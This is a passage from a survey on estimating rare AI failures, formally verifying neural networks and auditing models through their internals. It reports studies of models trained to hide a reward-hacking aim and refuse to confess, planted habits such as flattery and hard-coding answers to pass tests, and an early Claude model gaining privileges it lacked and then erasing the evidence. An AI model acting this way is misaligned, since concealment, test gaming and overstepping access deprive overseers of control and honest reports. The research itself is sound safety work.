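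Wu and colleagues proved that for networks of width $n$ with a fixed number of layers, the best version of their algorithm can reach a mean squared error of order $\varepsilon^2$ in a time of order $n/\varepsilon^2$, provided $\varepsilon^2$ is at most of order $1/n^2$. Sampling takes a time of order $n^2/\varepsilon^2$, because it needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs and each run multiplies by tables of $n^2$ weights, so the algorithm's advantage grows with width. The theorem concerns the average over networks with random weights, so it does not guarantee a good estimate for any particular network. It also covers only polynomial functions, although the experiments used others.

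Experiments with 256 neurons per layer compared the estimates with averages over about 17 billion random inputs. With two hidden layers, the mean squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than that of sampling with the same number of arithmetic operations. With four, it was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling. The comparison counts operations, not running time, and the current code spends most of its time on steps that add little to the count.

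They also estimated how often an activation near the end of a four-layer network exceeds a high threshold. With about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network, the algorithm had a relative error below 30% for events as rare as about two in a million. Plain sampling would need roughly six million runs to do that well. The algorithm outperformed the other methods until the events were nearly a hundred times rarer than that.

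All these networks were untrained, and their weights were independent random numbers. Training makes weights depend on each other in ways that the calculation ignores, and a trained network is useful because of those dependencies. The inputs also followed a simple formula, but no formula describes the messages people send to a chatbot.

Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a network with 8 neurons per layer to imitate a random one with 16. It worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates are reliable only while the weights are random. They cite a 2022 study by Fischer and colleagues, who used a similar method with means and covariances to train small networks on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits. But nobody has yet used cumulant propagation to measure a rare failure in a trained language model.

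### The conjecture about mechanistic estimates

Both papers on estimating rates from internals came from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which expects knowledge of a system's structure to help most when failures are rare. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a program that flags an output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. If each holds for one input in a million, and an analysis of the system shows that they are independent, then the probability of a catastrophe is $10^{-18}$. Estimating the three rates takes about three million runs, whereas finding a catastrophe by sampling would take about $10^{18}$. This estimate depends on the conditions being independent, and the experiment with 27 versions of one program showed how badly people can go wrong when they assume independence without such an analysis.

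ARC's conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that mechanistic estimates can always do at least as well as sampling. For every kind of network, it claims, there is an estimator $G$ that takes the weights $\theta$ and an explanation $\pi$ of how the network works. The explanation may be no longer than a fixed multiple of the list of weights. In the time that sampling needs for $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs, the estimator must satisfy

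$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta, \pi, c, \varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c, x)]\big)^2\Big] \leq \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x(M_\theta(c, x))\big].$$

Here $M_\theta(c, x)$ is the network's output on an input with two parts, and the task is to average over $x$ for a given $c$. The right-hand side is the error that sampling would have. The input includes $c$ because otherwise the explanation could just contain the answer, whereas a short explanation cannot contain the answers for every possible $c$.

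The estimator must also be mechanistic, a term ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, it must deduce its answer from the structure and may not assume that the inputs it has tried are typical. Suppose a crude analysis suggests that a network's average output is 0, but it outputs 1 on all hundred inputs tested. A sampler would estimate the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator would count those hundred inputs as 1 and all the others as 0, unless the explanation gave a reason to expect the same output elsewhere.

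The argument for the conjecture is that large regularities have causes. If a circuit outputs 1 on 49% of its inputs when a simple analysis predicts 50%, and the difference is too large to be chance, something in the circuit must produce it, and the explanation could identify what. Or perhaps only ten of the input bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation then need only identify those ten bits, because the estimator can try the combinations itself. This argument is a reason to look for such explanations, but it does not prove that short ones always exist.

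Wu and colleagues call the conjecture bold. It would imply, for example, that someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about the rules and the programs' strategies, without having them play. Even if the conjecture is true, an explanation is useful only if people can find it. ARC therefore proposes a second version of the conjecture, in which an algorithm builds the explanation while the network trains, using at most a fixed multiple of the computation that training requires. ARC does not expect people to understand these explanations, which might be as large as the network.

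In 2025 ARC reported progress on both random networks and trained networks with two layers. A weaker version of the conjecture, which ARC calls the average case, requires only that estimators match sampling on average over random networks. The theorem about wide networks is an average-case result. ARC has also started a public contest with the competition platform AIcrowd to improve the estimates, again using networks with random weights.

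## Proofs about a neural network that cover every input

ARC's estimates are meant to be accurate about a network's average output, but they don't limit its output on any particular input. A proof can limit the output for every input in a stated region, much as the invariant in the program for repeated addition covers every pair of numbers. Programs called verifiers search for such proofs by working directly from the network's weights.

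### Bounds and cases

A network with two inputs is enough to show the main techniques. The inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ can be any numbers between 0 and 1, and the network computes

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_2 - x_1), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2.$$

$h_1$ and $h_2$ are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave a positive sum unchanged and replace a negative sum with 0. Suppose the specification requires that $y$ never exceed 1.

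In bound propagation, the verifier works out the range of each value from the ranges in the layer before. Since $x_1 - x_2$ lies between −1 and 1, $h_1$ lies between 0 and 1, and so does $h_2$. Adding the two upper limits gives $y \leq 2$. This bound is true but too weak, because it allows for both units being 1 at once, even though at least one of them is always 0.

Case splitting removes the error. If $x_1 \geq x_2$, then $h_2$ is 0 and $y = x_1 - x_2$, which is at most 1. If $x_1 < x_2$, then $h_1$ is 0 and $y = x_2 - x_1$, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so $y \leq 1$.

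A verifier can sometimes avoid splitting by keeping formulas as bounds instead of single numbers. For any $z$ between −1 and 1, $\max(0, z)$ is at most $(z+1)/2$. Therefore

$$y \leq \frac{x_1 - x_2 + 1}{2} + \frac{x_2 - x_1 + 1}{2} = 1.$$

But these bounds are too loose to prove that $y$ never exceeds $x_1 + x_2$, because they allow $y$ to be 1 when both inputs are 0. Splitting proves this claim too, because in the first case $x_1 - x_2$ is at most $x_1 + x_2$, and the second case is similar. The best verifiers combine the two techniques and split only where the bounds are too loose.

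Each ReLU can be on or off, so a network with $n$ of them may need $2^n$ cases. For 300 units, that is about $2 \times 10^{90}$. But many units cannot change state within a small region of inputs. If $x_1$ is between 0.8 and 0.9 and $x_2$ is between 0.1 and 0.2, for example, $h_2$ is always 0 and the verifier doesn't need to split into cases.

A verifier can also split the inputs. Halving both ranges cuts the square of possible inputs into four smaller squares, and the verifier can then use simple interval bounds to prove $y \leq 1$ in each. This works well for a network with few inputs. Halving every range gives 32 boxes for five inputs, but more than $10^{900}$ for the 3,072 numbers in a small colour picture.

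Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Every known method for solving an NP-complete problem takes exponential time in the worst case. Checking a network can be this hard because a network can encode a logic puzzle. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are each 0 or 1, the unit $\max(0, 1 - a - b - c)$ gives 1 when all three are 0 and 0 otherwise, so it detects when the condition "at least one of these is 1" fails. A network with one such unit for each condition can count the failures, and further units can rule out inputs other than 0 and 1. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the count can be 0 would also solve every such puzzle quickly.

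The result concerns the networks that are hardest to verify, and others may be much easier. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a yearly contest between verifiers. One problem set consists of 100 networks that encode puzzles with up to 100 variables, and four verifiers solved the whole set.

### Collision avoidance and the yearly competition

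Katz and colleagues tested their verifier, Reluplex, on 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that warns unmanned aircraft of collisions. Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five numbers that describe the aircraft and a nearby intruder. Its five outputs determine whether the aircraft should turn or can keep its course. Earlier verifiers for this kind of task had worked only on very small networks, such as one with a single layer of 10 to 20 units.

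Reluplex treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables and temporarily allows values that violate the ReLU function. It fixes these violations one at a time and splits a ReLU into cases only when necessary. Katz and colleagues used it to prove, for example, that the networks always output "clear of conflict" if the intruder is far enough away, and never do so if it is close and on a collision course.

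The first attempts to verify the ACAS Xu properties took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, the organisers set 186 checks on these networks, with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three verifiers completed all 186, proving the property in 139 cases and finding an input that violated it in the other 47.

Eleven teams entered that year, compared with eight in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The table shows some of the 2026 results for the winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines formula bounds with splitting.

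| Network | Weights | Inputs | Checks | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 |
| Databases and video streaming | 33,000–37 million | 1–308 | 194 | 194 | 0 |
| Pictures, small transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
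| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| Photographs (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 |

The properties to be proved vary as much as the networks. For the databases, one requirement is that the prediction error stays within a limit. For pictures, the property is usually local robustness, meaning that the network gives the same answer for every picture close to a chosen one. The 18 checks on VGGNet16, the largest network, allowed anywhere from one to all 150,528 pixel values to change.

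A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN completed every check on VGGNet16 but only 123 of 200 on transformers with fewer than a thousandth as many weights. Transformers, the kind of network that language models use, involve more kinds of operations than ReLU networks. The organisers of the transformer problem set had also removed the checks that a simple method could settle.

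The sentence classifiers come closest to a chatbot's work. One must recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The researchers rewrote each sentence in several ways, drew the smallest box around the resulting lists, and used verifiers to try to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. A proof covers only the small classifier, and a rewording that nobody tried may fall outside the box. A point in the box where the classifier gives the wrong answer may not correspond to any real sentence.

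Verifiers can themselves be wrong. Another entry, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 cases involving the picture transformers. But the organisers had mostly left out cases with known violations, so this set was unlikely to expose a false proof, and ACT gave ten incorrect results elsewhere. Even α,β-CROWN gave one incorrect result, on problems designed to hide violations from the usual searches. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers had created it in two months with an AI programming tool. Confidence in these proofs rests partly on behavioural tests of the verifiers. Ladner and colleagues name a longer-term goal of requiring verifiers to produce proofs that others can check.

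Many verifiers also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but a computer that runs the network rounds the numbers, and different software may round them differently. An input very close to the limit may therefore violate the property on one machine and satisfy it on another. Dijkstra's advice to list the conditions a proof needs applies to rounding too.

The competition also checks each network on its own. Sasaki and colleagues (2026) report on a companion contest that checks the whole controlled system. The difference would matter for aircraft, because advice that looks right at each moment could still lead to a collision if it alternated between left and right.

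### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

Verifiers like these usually don't need an explanation of what the network's parts are for. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues asked in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) whether such an explanation makes proofs shorter. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. With $64^4$ possible inputs, or about 17 million, they could also check every one. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of them.

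Gross and colleagues studied the weights and found that the models work in two steps. A model first gives each number a share of its attention, and raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4. The model then copies the numbers in proportion to these shares. If the input is 49, 49, 50 and 49, the 50 gets about 53% of the attention. If the other three numbers are much smaller, the 50 gets nearly all of it. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

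They used this knowledge in 102 proof strategies, each of which computes a lower limit on a model's accuracy over all inputs. The table gives three of them, with proof length measured in arithmetic operations.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Treat the model's parts separately | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Also use how the parts work | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |

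The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first because it checks only sequences with at most three different numbers. Instead of the input 50, 12, 7, 30, for example, it checks simpler sequences such as 50, 12, 12, 30 and 50, 7, 7, 30. Attention produces a weighted average, so a mixture of 12 and 7 can't do more harm than the worse of the two would alone. If the model gets the simpler sequences right, allowing for any effect of order, it also gets the original right.

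The third proof saves more work by considering even fewer sequences. Some other strategies also replace the table of attention scores with its dominant pattern, which is about 620 times as strong as the next. But a shorter proof must still allow for everything it leaves out. Where nobody knows how the remaining parts combine, it must assume they combine in the worst possible way.

Suppose, for example, that a right answer leads by 40 points, and a hundred unexplained parts can each change the lead by 1 point in either direction. If the changes are independent and equally likely to go either way, they typically add up to about 10 points, so the answer is almost always right. But a proof must allow for a change of 100 points, which is more than the lead, so it fails. An average-case estimate can treat the unexplained parts as random, so it may succeed where a proof fails. Gross and colleagues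 consider this build-up of unexplained errors a key obstacle to short proofs. One proof as short as the third, but with a cruder treatment of the unexplained parts, guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.0003%.

Sampling measures accuracy at least as well as the short proofs do. About 62 random runs without an error would support the second proof's lower bound of 95.3% with 95% confidence. The proof makes that bound certain, and it also tests people's explanation of how the model works. If the explanation is wrong, a proof based on it will guarantee little.

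*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used proofs in this way. The networks had learned to combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as the ways of reordering a set of objects. The paper found structure that earlier explanations of such networks had missed. Its own explanation led to useful guarantees for a large fraction of the networks, and many of the others turned out to work differently.

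People have to write these proofs by hand, which *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) calls the main bottleneck for larger models. The paper proposes starting from a crosscoder, a second network that learns to describe a model's activations with features shared across its layers. This could reduce the manual work, but no one has yet shown that such proofs are feasible for a large language model.

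*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports checks on GPT-2, a trained language model with 124 million weights. For 50 text samples, the paper's method tried to certify that small changes to the numbers inside the model would not change its choice of next token. At one size of change, it succeeded for 40% of the samples. This result relies on a safety factor of 2, which the researchers chose by experiment. A factor of 1.5 had given 54%, but some of the method's certificates were false. With a factor of 2, random trials and deliberate searches found no false ones. That is good evidence for the method, but it comes from tests, so the certificates are not strict proofs.

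### Which limits better methods could remove

A proof that a model "does no harm" would need a formula for harm, and nobody can write one, just as nobody can for "helpful" or "safe". One of the competition's problem sets suggests a partial workaround. One network draws a picture of a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier treats the two as one network and checks that the distances agree. A developer could similarly use a second model to score replies for harm, and try to prove that the scores stay low. Any mistakes in the scoring model would then carry over to the proof. Faster verifiers would not help, because the difficulty is in stating the requirement formally. This is much less of a problem for narrow requirements such as those for ACAS Xu.

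Another objection is that most guarantees cover only small regions around chosen inputs. In the tests of vision transformers, each of the 3,072 numbers in a picture could change by at most one step on a scale of 256. That region contains about $3^{3072}$, or $10^{1465}$, pictures, far more than anyone could test, but the next photograph a camera takes will almost certainly lie outside it.

Sampling can make such proofs more useful by estimating how often they will be possible for new inputs. One network in the competition's report classified 83.5% of 10,000 test pictures correctly. For 66% of the 10,000, a verifier also proved that the answer would stay right if every pixel value changed by up to 2/255. If new pictures come from the same source, the same guarantee should be provable for about two thirds of them.

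Some guarantees cover more than small regions. The safety certificates for controllers had to hold for every state within fixed limits, and the proofs by Gross and colleagues concern all 17 million inputs. These sets of cases are easy to describe, but the set of every picture of a stop sign is not, so proofs about vision systems are restricted to small regions partly because of the task itself. For language models, the restriction comes from present methods, since the set of all prompts up to a given length is easy to define.

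However, a claim about all those prompts may be false. A chatbot that repeats text on request can produce almost any sentence, so no verifier can prove that it will never write a particular one. Developers might have to settle for a limit on how often a given output occurs. The method of Gross and colleagues can express such a limit, but it requires a formula for the probability of each prompt, and nobody has one for the prompts that chatbot users send.

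The remaining obstacle is the amount of computation required, and the hardness result means that some of it is probably unavoidable. Yet developers do not need a verifier that is fast on every possible network. They can train networks to be easier to verify, but on six picture classifiers trained this way, α,β-CROWN still failed to finish 2,994 of 60,000 checks within 1,000 seconds each. An open language model with 70 billion weights is about 500 times as large as VGGNet16, and nearly a million times as large as the picture transformers on which 77 of the 200 checks remained unproved. Better methods may narrow that gap, since the hardness result does not show that a particular trained model must be among the worst cases.

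## Whether reading a network's internals finds faults that tests miss

Nobody can yet prove that a large language model will never misbehave, but inspecting its weights and activations may still reveal a fault. This is easier because inspectors need to find only one real fault, and an ordinary test can often confirm it once they know where to look. Inspection adds to testing only if it finds faults that testers with the same time and skill would miss.

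### What the tools measure

The small network described earlier, which tracks three topics with two neurons, is enough to show how the main tools work. It represents topic A as (1, 0), topic B as (−0.5, 0.87) and topic C as (−0.5, −0.87).

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations whose topic they already know. A probe for topic B might compute

$$s = -0.5\,h_1 + 0.87\,h_2,$$

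where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the two activations. The score is about 1 for topic B and about −0.5 for A or C, so a threshold of 0.25 separates them. But if all three topics come up together, both activations are 0, the score is 0 and the probe misses topic B. Researchers whose examples each contained one topic would not notice.

A sparse autoencoder looks for such directions without labels. It is a second network that rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

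$$h \approx f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_k d_k,$$

where nearly all the numbers $f_i$ are zero. The activations for topic B could be one direction, (−0.5, 0.87), or a mixture of (−1, 0) and (0, 1). Training favours the version with fewer terms. Researchers call each direction a feature and label it by looking at the texts that activate it, so a label such as "AI regulation" is a guess from examples.

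Two newer tools put activations into words. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a tool in which one model describes a list of activations in English and another tries to rebuild the list from the description.

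In an intervention, researchers change some activations while the model runs and watch what happens to the output. They may set the activations to zero, copy them from a run on another input, or add a direction to them, as in the experiments on suppressing evaluation awareness.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that these outputs are easy to overinterpret. A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but the model may not use it. For example, language models encode grammatical properties that they do not need for their task. An intervention can show that certain activations affect the behaviour, but not what they do. If researchers switch off part of a network, later parts may compensate, so a small effect does not prove that the part was unimportant.

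### Experiments with planted faults

Researchers can measure how well these tools find faults only if they know what the faults are, so they train models to have particular ones. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a language model the hidden aim of getting high scores from its reward model, the program that scores its answers during training, even where those scores are mistaken. They trained the model on documents about such mistakes, then trained it to exploit some of them and to conceal that it did so. Four teams examined the model without knowing any of this. The three that could use its weights and training data found the hidden aim, but the fourth, which could only send it messages, did not.

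This result is weaker evidence for inspection than it looks, because the successful teams had both the weights and the training data. The data included the documents about the reward model's mistakes, so a team could find the main clue by searching text, without looking at the weights. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) report in *The Model Organism Lottery* that sparse features did help. But no team had only the weights or only the data, so the result cannot show which advantage mattered.

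Planting the fault may also have made it easier to find. *How to train your model organism* (2026) lists five things researchers can measure in a model with a planted fault. Marks and colleagues reported how often their model showed the planted behaviour, but not whether its general abilities had suffered or its activations had become unnatural.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared tools on a larger scale. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

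The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could chat with the model in every audit. An audit succeeded if any of the auditor's ten final guesses matched the planted behaviour, so wrong guesses were not penalised. The table gives some of the success rates.

| What the auditor had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
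| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text for the model to continue, with openings from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Messages the model writes in the user's place, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Replies whose first words a helper model chooses | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools work by prompting, and they helped only because a second model wrote many varied prompts. When the auditor had to write its own prompts, they did no better than ordinary chat.

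Tools that use internals helped with some models. For models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, they lowered it by three or four percentage points. Honesty steering did harm because it often produced confessions to faults the models did not have, and the auditor followed these false leads.

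One of the planted behaviours was scepticism about laws to regulate AI. With ordinary chat, the auditor found it in one of 16 attempts on one model. It succeeded in eight when sparse features related to AI governance led it to ask about specific policies, so internals can point to a fault that ordinary chat misses. Activation oracles led to 14 successes, but two of the prompting tools led to 15 each. Another planted behaviour was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, and none of the internal tools helped the auditor find it. The auditor found it by having the model write messages in the user's place, which often claimed to come from people at Anthropic and so suggested what to test.

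An auditor can have a useful clue and still miss a fault. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing special cases for the tests. Its sparse features pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. A more capable auditor might have made better use of the same features, so the success rates depend on the auditor as well as the tools.

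### Whether the auditor could simply have asked

An auditor may find a fault with an internal tool without having needed the tool, because the model would have revealed the fault if asked. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to separate such cases from those where the tool helped. They trained 720 small models to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule about a form with ten fields. For example, a model might answer yes only if logging is off and a risk score is above 70. Some models learned to explain their true rule, some learned to give a false explanation based on other fields, and some learned no explanation.

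An auditor saw a model's answers on ten random forms and the output of at most one tool, then tried to predict the model's answers on 90 other forms. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over rules that use one to four fields.

| What the auditor had besides ten answers | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
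| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| No language model: a vote among rules that fit | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

Relevance patching uses gradients to estimate how much each field affects the model's choice between yes and no. It helped whether or not the model's explanation was honest, but asking the model worked better when the explanation was true. Sparse features and circuit tracing, which tries to map the steps of a computation, did not reliably help.

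Zhong and colleagues also examined why the tools differed. Whether a field belonged to the hidden rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores, but only about 2% or less for sparse features and for a method that reads the model's provisional predictions at intermediate layers. Scores from those two methods mostly reflected what was on the form and hardly reflected how the model used it.

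The last row of the table comes from a simple program that did not use the network's internals. It generated many rules of the right general form, kept those that fitted the ten answers and combined their votes. With false explanations, it did almost as well as relevance patching. It had the advantage of searching only among rules of the right kind, much as someone testing a turnstile benefits from knowing that the turnstile has at most two states. Auditors of an ordinary language model would not know what kind of rule to look for.

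All these experiments measure how easily people can find a fault planted in a particular way. Szablewski and colleagues gave 61 small models one of three harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turns to military matters. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. Activation oracles led to a correct identification 41.1% of the time on average. The researchers then trained further models to imitate the answers of the first ones, and the rate fell to 16.3%. When they built the habit into a normal stage of the original training, the rate was 10.8%. The habit was therefore harder to find inside some models than inside others that showed it about equally often. Their best results also required comparing a model's activations with those from before the habit was planted, and auditors of a new model often have no similar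 model to compare it with.

### Faults that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations instead. In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained a function called with the numbers 10 and 2. In 26 of 30 attempts, it gave the range of returned values as 2 to 9, when the right answer was 2 to 11. The names of the function's inputs, "max" and "min", caused the mistake. When the researchers changed them to "a" and "b", the model made it only once in 30 attempts.

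The researchers collected many such cases and asked an auditor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, to predict whether a proposed change to the prompt would change the behaviour. The auditor could use sparse features, an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder. None of these tools made its predictions better than reading the transcript alone, for either of two models, and auditor models from OpenAI and Google gave similar results.

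Karvonen and colleagues suggest why planted faults are easier to find. If a model has learned to keep a word secret, that word may show up in its activations even though it appears nowhere in the conversation. The cause of a natural mistake is usually already in the prompt, so it does not stand out. The autoencoder usually described both the cause and the behaviour, but it described one as causing the other in only 0.6% of the cases where the change mattered.

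This result covers only tools that read activations without changing them. The researchers excluded interventions because an auditor who could change the activations might find the answer by experiment instead of predicting it. They also chose behaviours whose causes they could show by editing the prompt, a choice that favours behavioural tests. Internal tools might be more useful for questions that editing the prompt cannot settle, such as whether a model represented its situation as a likely test without saying so.

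Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, describe an example from Anthropic's audits. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, descriptions of the model's activations suggested that it was sometimes thinking about a grader, although neither the prompt nor its answer mentioned grading. Someone who read only the outputs would have had no reason to suspect this.

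In the other example, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to gain privileges it had not been given, then removed the evidence. The record of its actions already showed both steps, but the descriptions added a motive by presenting the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. Without them, the model may only have been tidying up. If the descriptions were accurate, it was concealing what it had done, which calls for a different remedy.

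It is hard to know whether the descriptions were accurate. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* acknowledges that nobody can check a description directly, because nobody knows what the activations mean. The company instead counts a description as good if another model can rebuild the activations from it.

A description can identify something without explaining it, as a serial number does. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev with a similar tool. The tool's explanations were enough to pick out the right activations from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple probes classified the same activations better. Bazzani and Mossing found a related problem when they trained autoencoders for 500 steps. All their measures of usefulness improved over the first 100 steps, but some then declined while the rebuilt activations kept getting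 more accurate.

Another worry is that the tool may just paraphrase the text around the activations. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested twelve models that had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The tool's descriptions named the word at 14% to 27% of the positions examined. Copying nearby text cannot explain this, although the tool could have inferred the word from the hints.

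A stronger model may sometimes be able to replace the internal tool. Bazzani and Mossing asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to judge writers' native languages and the historical periods of books. It usually did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the text, so the activations contained knowledge that it could not easily report. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was far more accurate than Qwen from the text alone. This suggests using strong models to read the outputs of weaker ones, but a developer whose newest model is also its strongest has no stronger model to use.

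### Inspection also depends on chosen cases

Inspectors can read every weight, but most of their conclusions depend on which inputs they examine. If a probe recognises all of 300 known cases of deception, they can use the bound of $3/n$ to say with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of cases from the same source. The bound does not apply to other kinds of deception. People must also label cases as deceptive before they can train the probe, so a kind that nobody has thought of will probably be missing from both its training and its test.

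Explanations of features have the same weakness. A common check is whether a feature's label predicts when the feature will be active on new text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that a label may pass this check because it describes something that merely tends to occur alongside what the feature responds to. Suppose a feature responds to apologies and someone labels it "customer complaints". The label might predict the feature well on emails to a shop, but it would fail on love letters, which can contain apologies without customer complaints.

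In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list false confidence from a partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using inspection methods for safety. They also doubt that current inspection methods are sufficient for the failures that behavioural methods handle badly. An inspector who finds nothing may, like a tester, have examined the wrong inputs, but may also have looked in the wrong layer or used a tool that cannot represent the fault.

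### When several explanations fit

Testing more inputs may not help distinguish between two explanations if both predict the same outputs for those inputs. For example, the network used earlier to illustrate proofs outputs the sum of two units, $h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2)$ and $h_2 = \max(0,\, x_2 - x_1)$.

The network never uses the larger number as an intermediate step. Someone could still propose that it finds the larger number as $x_2 + h_1$ and the smaller as $x_1 - h_1$, then subtracts, because this gives the right output for every input. A probe that reads the inputs and $h_1$ would even recover the larger number exactly.

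Intervening on $h_2$ refutes the proposed explanation. If $x_1$ is 0.2 and $x_2$ is 0.7, then $h_1$ is 0, $h_2$ is 0.5 and the output is 0.5. Setting $h_2$ to zero reduces the output to 0, but the explanation does not mention $h_2$ and so predicts no change.

Now suppose someone says that the network finds the larger number as $x_1 + h_2$ and the smaller as $x_1 - h_1$. The difference is

$$(x_1 + h_2) - (x_1 - h_1) = h_1 + h_2,$$

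which is the network's own formula. This explanation therefore predicts the right output whatever values an experimenter gives to $h_1$ and $h_2$. So does the plainer explanation that the network subtracts in both orders, keeps whichever result is positive and never finds the larger number at all. No intervention on these two units can show which is right.

Researchers call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one the evidence allows. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, cite a 2025 result by Méloux and colleagues that two common ways of explaining networks are not identifiable. A circuit, or set of connected parts, can fit several algorithms, and an algorithm can fit several circuits. Hu and colleagues report that separate training runs of a sparse autoencoder may also find different individual features, although the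 broader sets of directions they cover are more stable.

In the example, the two surviving explanations agree on every input, so an inspector who only wants to predict the output can use either. The ambiguity is a problem if explanations agree on the inputs examined but differ on others. "This model refuses dangerous requests" and "this model refuses requests that contain certain dangerous words" may fit the same thousand prompts, but only the first predicts a refusal when a user makes a dangerous request without those words.

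Sun and Toneva also show that people can sometimes compare mechanisms without describing them. They wrote six algorithms for deciding whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. They built 100 networks for each algorithm, all at least 96% accurate, and used the networks' activations to calculate a similarity score between 0 and 1. The score averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so networks that gave nearly the same answers looked clearly different inside. An inspector could use such a difference as a warning that two models with equal test scores may fail on different inputs, though it would not show which ones.

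### How far better evidence can answer the objection

Researchers usually respond to the problem of several explanations by intervening more carefully. Hu and colleagues want them to state what a part supposedly does and work out in advance what should and should not change if they disturb it. Their example is a mouse brain region with two halves that prepares a movement. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity recovered, but when they silenced both, activity did not recover before the movement was due. Together, the two experiments showed that each half could restore the other, which neither would have shown alone.

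Intervening on a network is easier than on a brain, because researchers can repeat a run exactly and change one number. But they still have to choose the inputs and which parts to change, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of parts. Careful interventions can therefore rule out many wrong explanations of a behaviour that someone has already noticed, but they are less useful for finding behaviour that nobody suspects.

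One way to check a tool is to test it on faults its makers have not seen. Zhong and colleagues had an AI programming agent spend about 25 hours improving their auditor, using only models that decided whether to buy a car. The final version beat relevance patching by 2.0 percentage points on those models, by 1.4 points on models that made other kinds of decision, and by 0.8 points on models with false explanations. The improvement was small and mostly within the margin of error, but it did not depend entirely on the cases used to develop the auditor. For large models, the harder task is to plant unseen faults that resemble natural ones.

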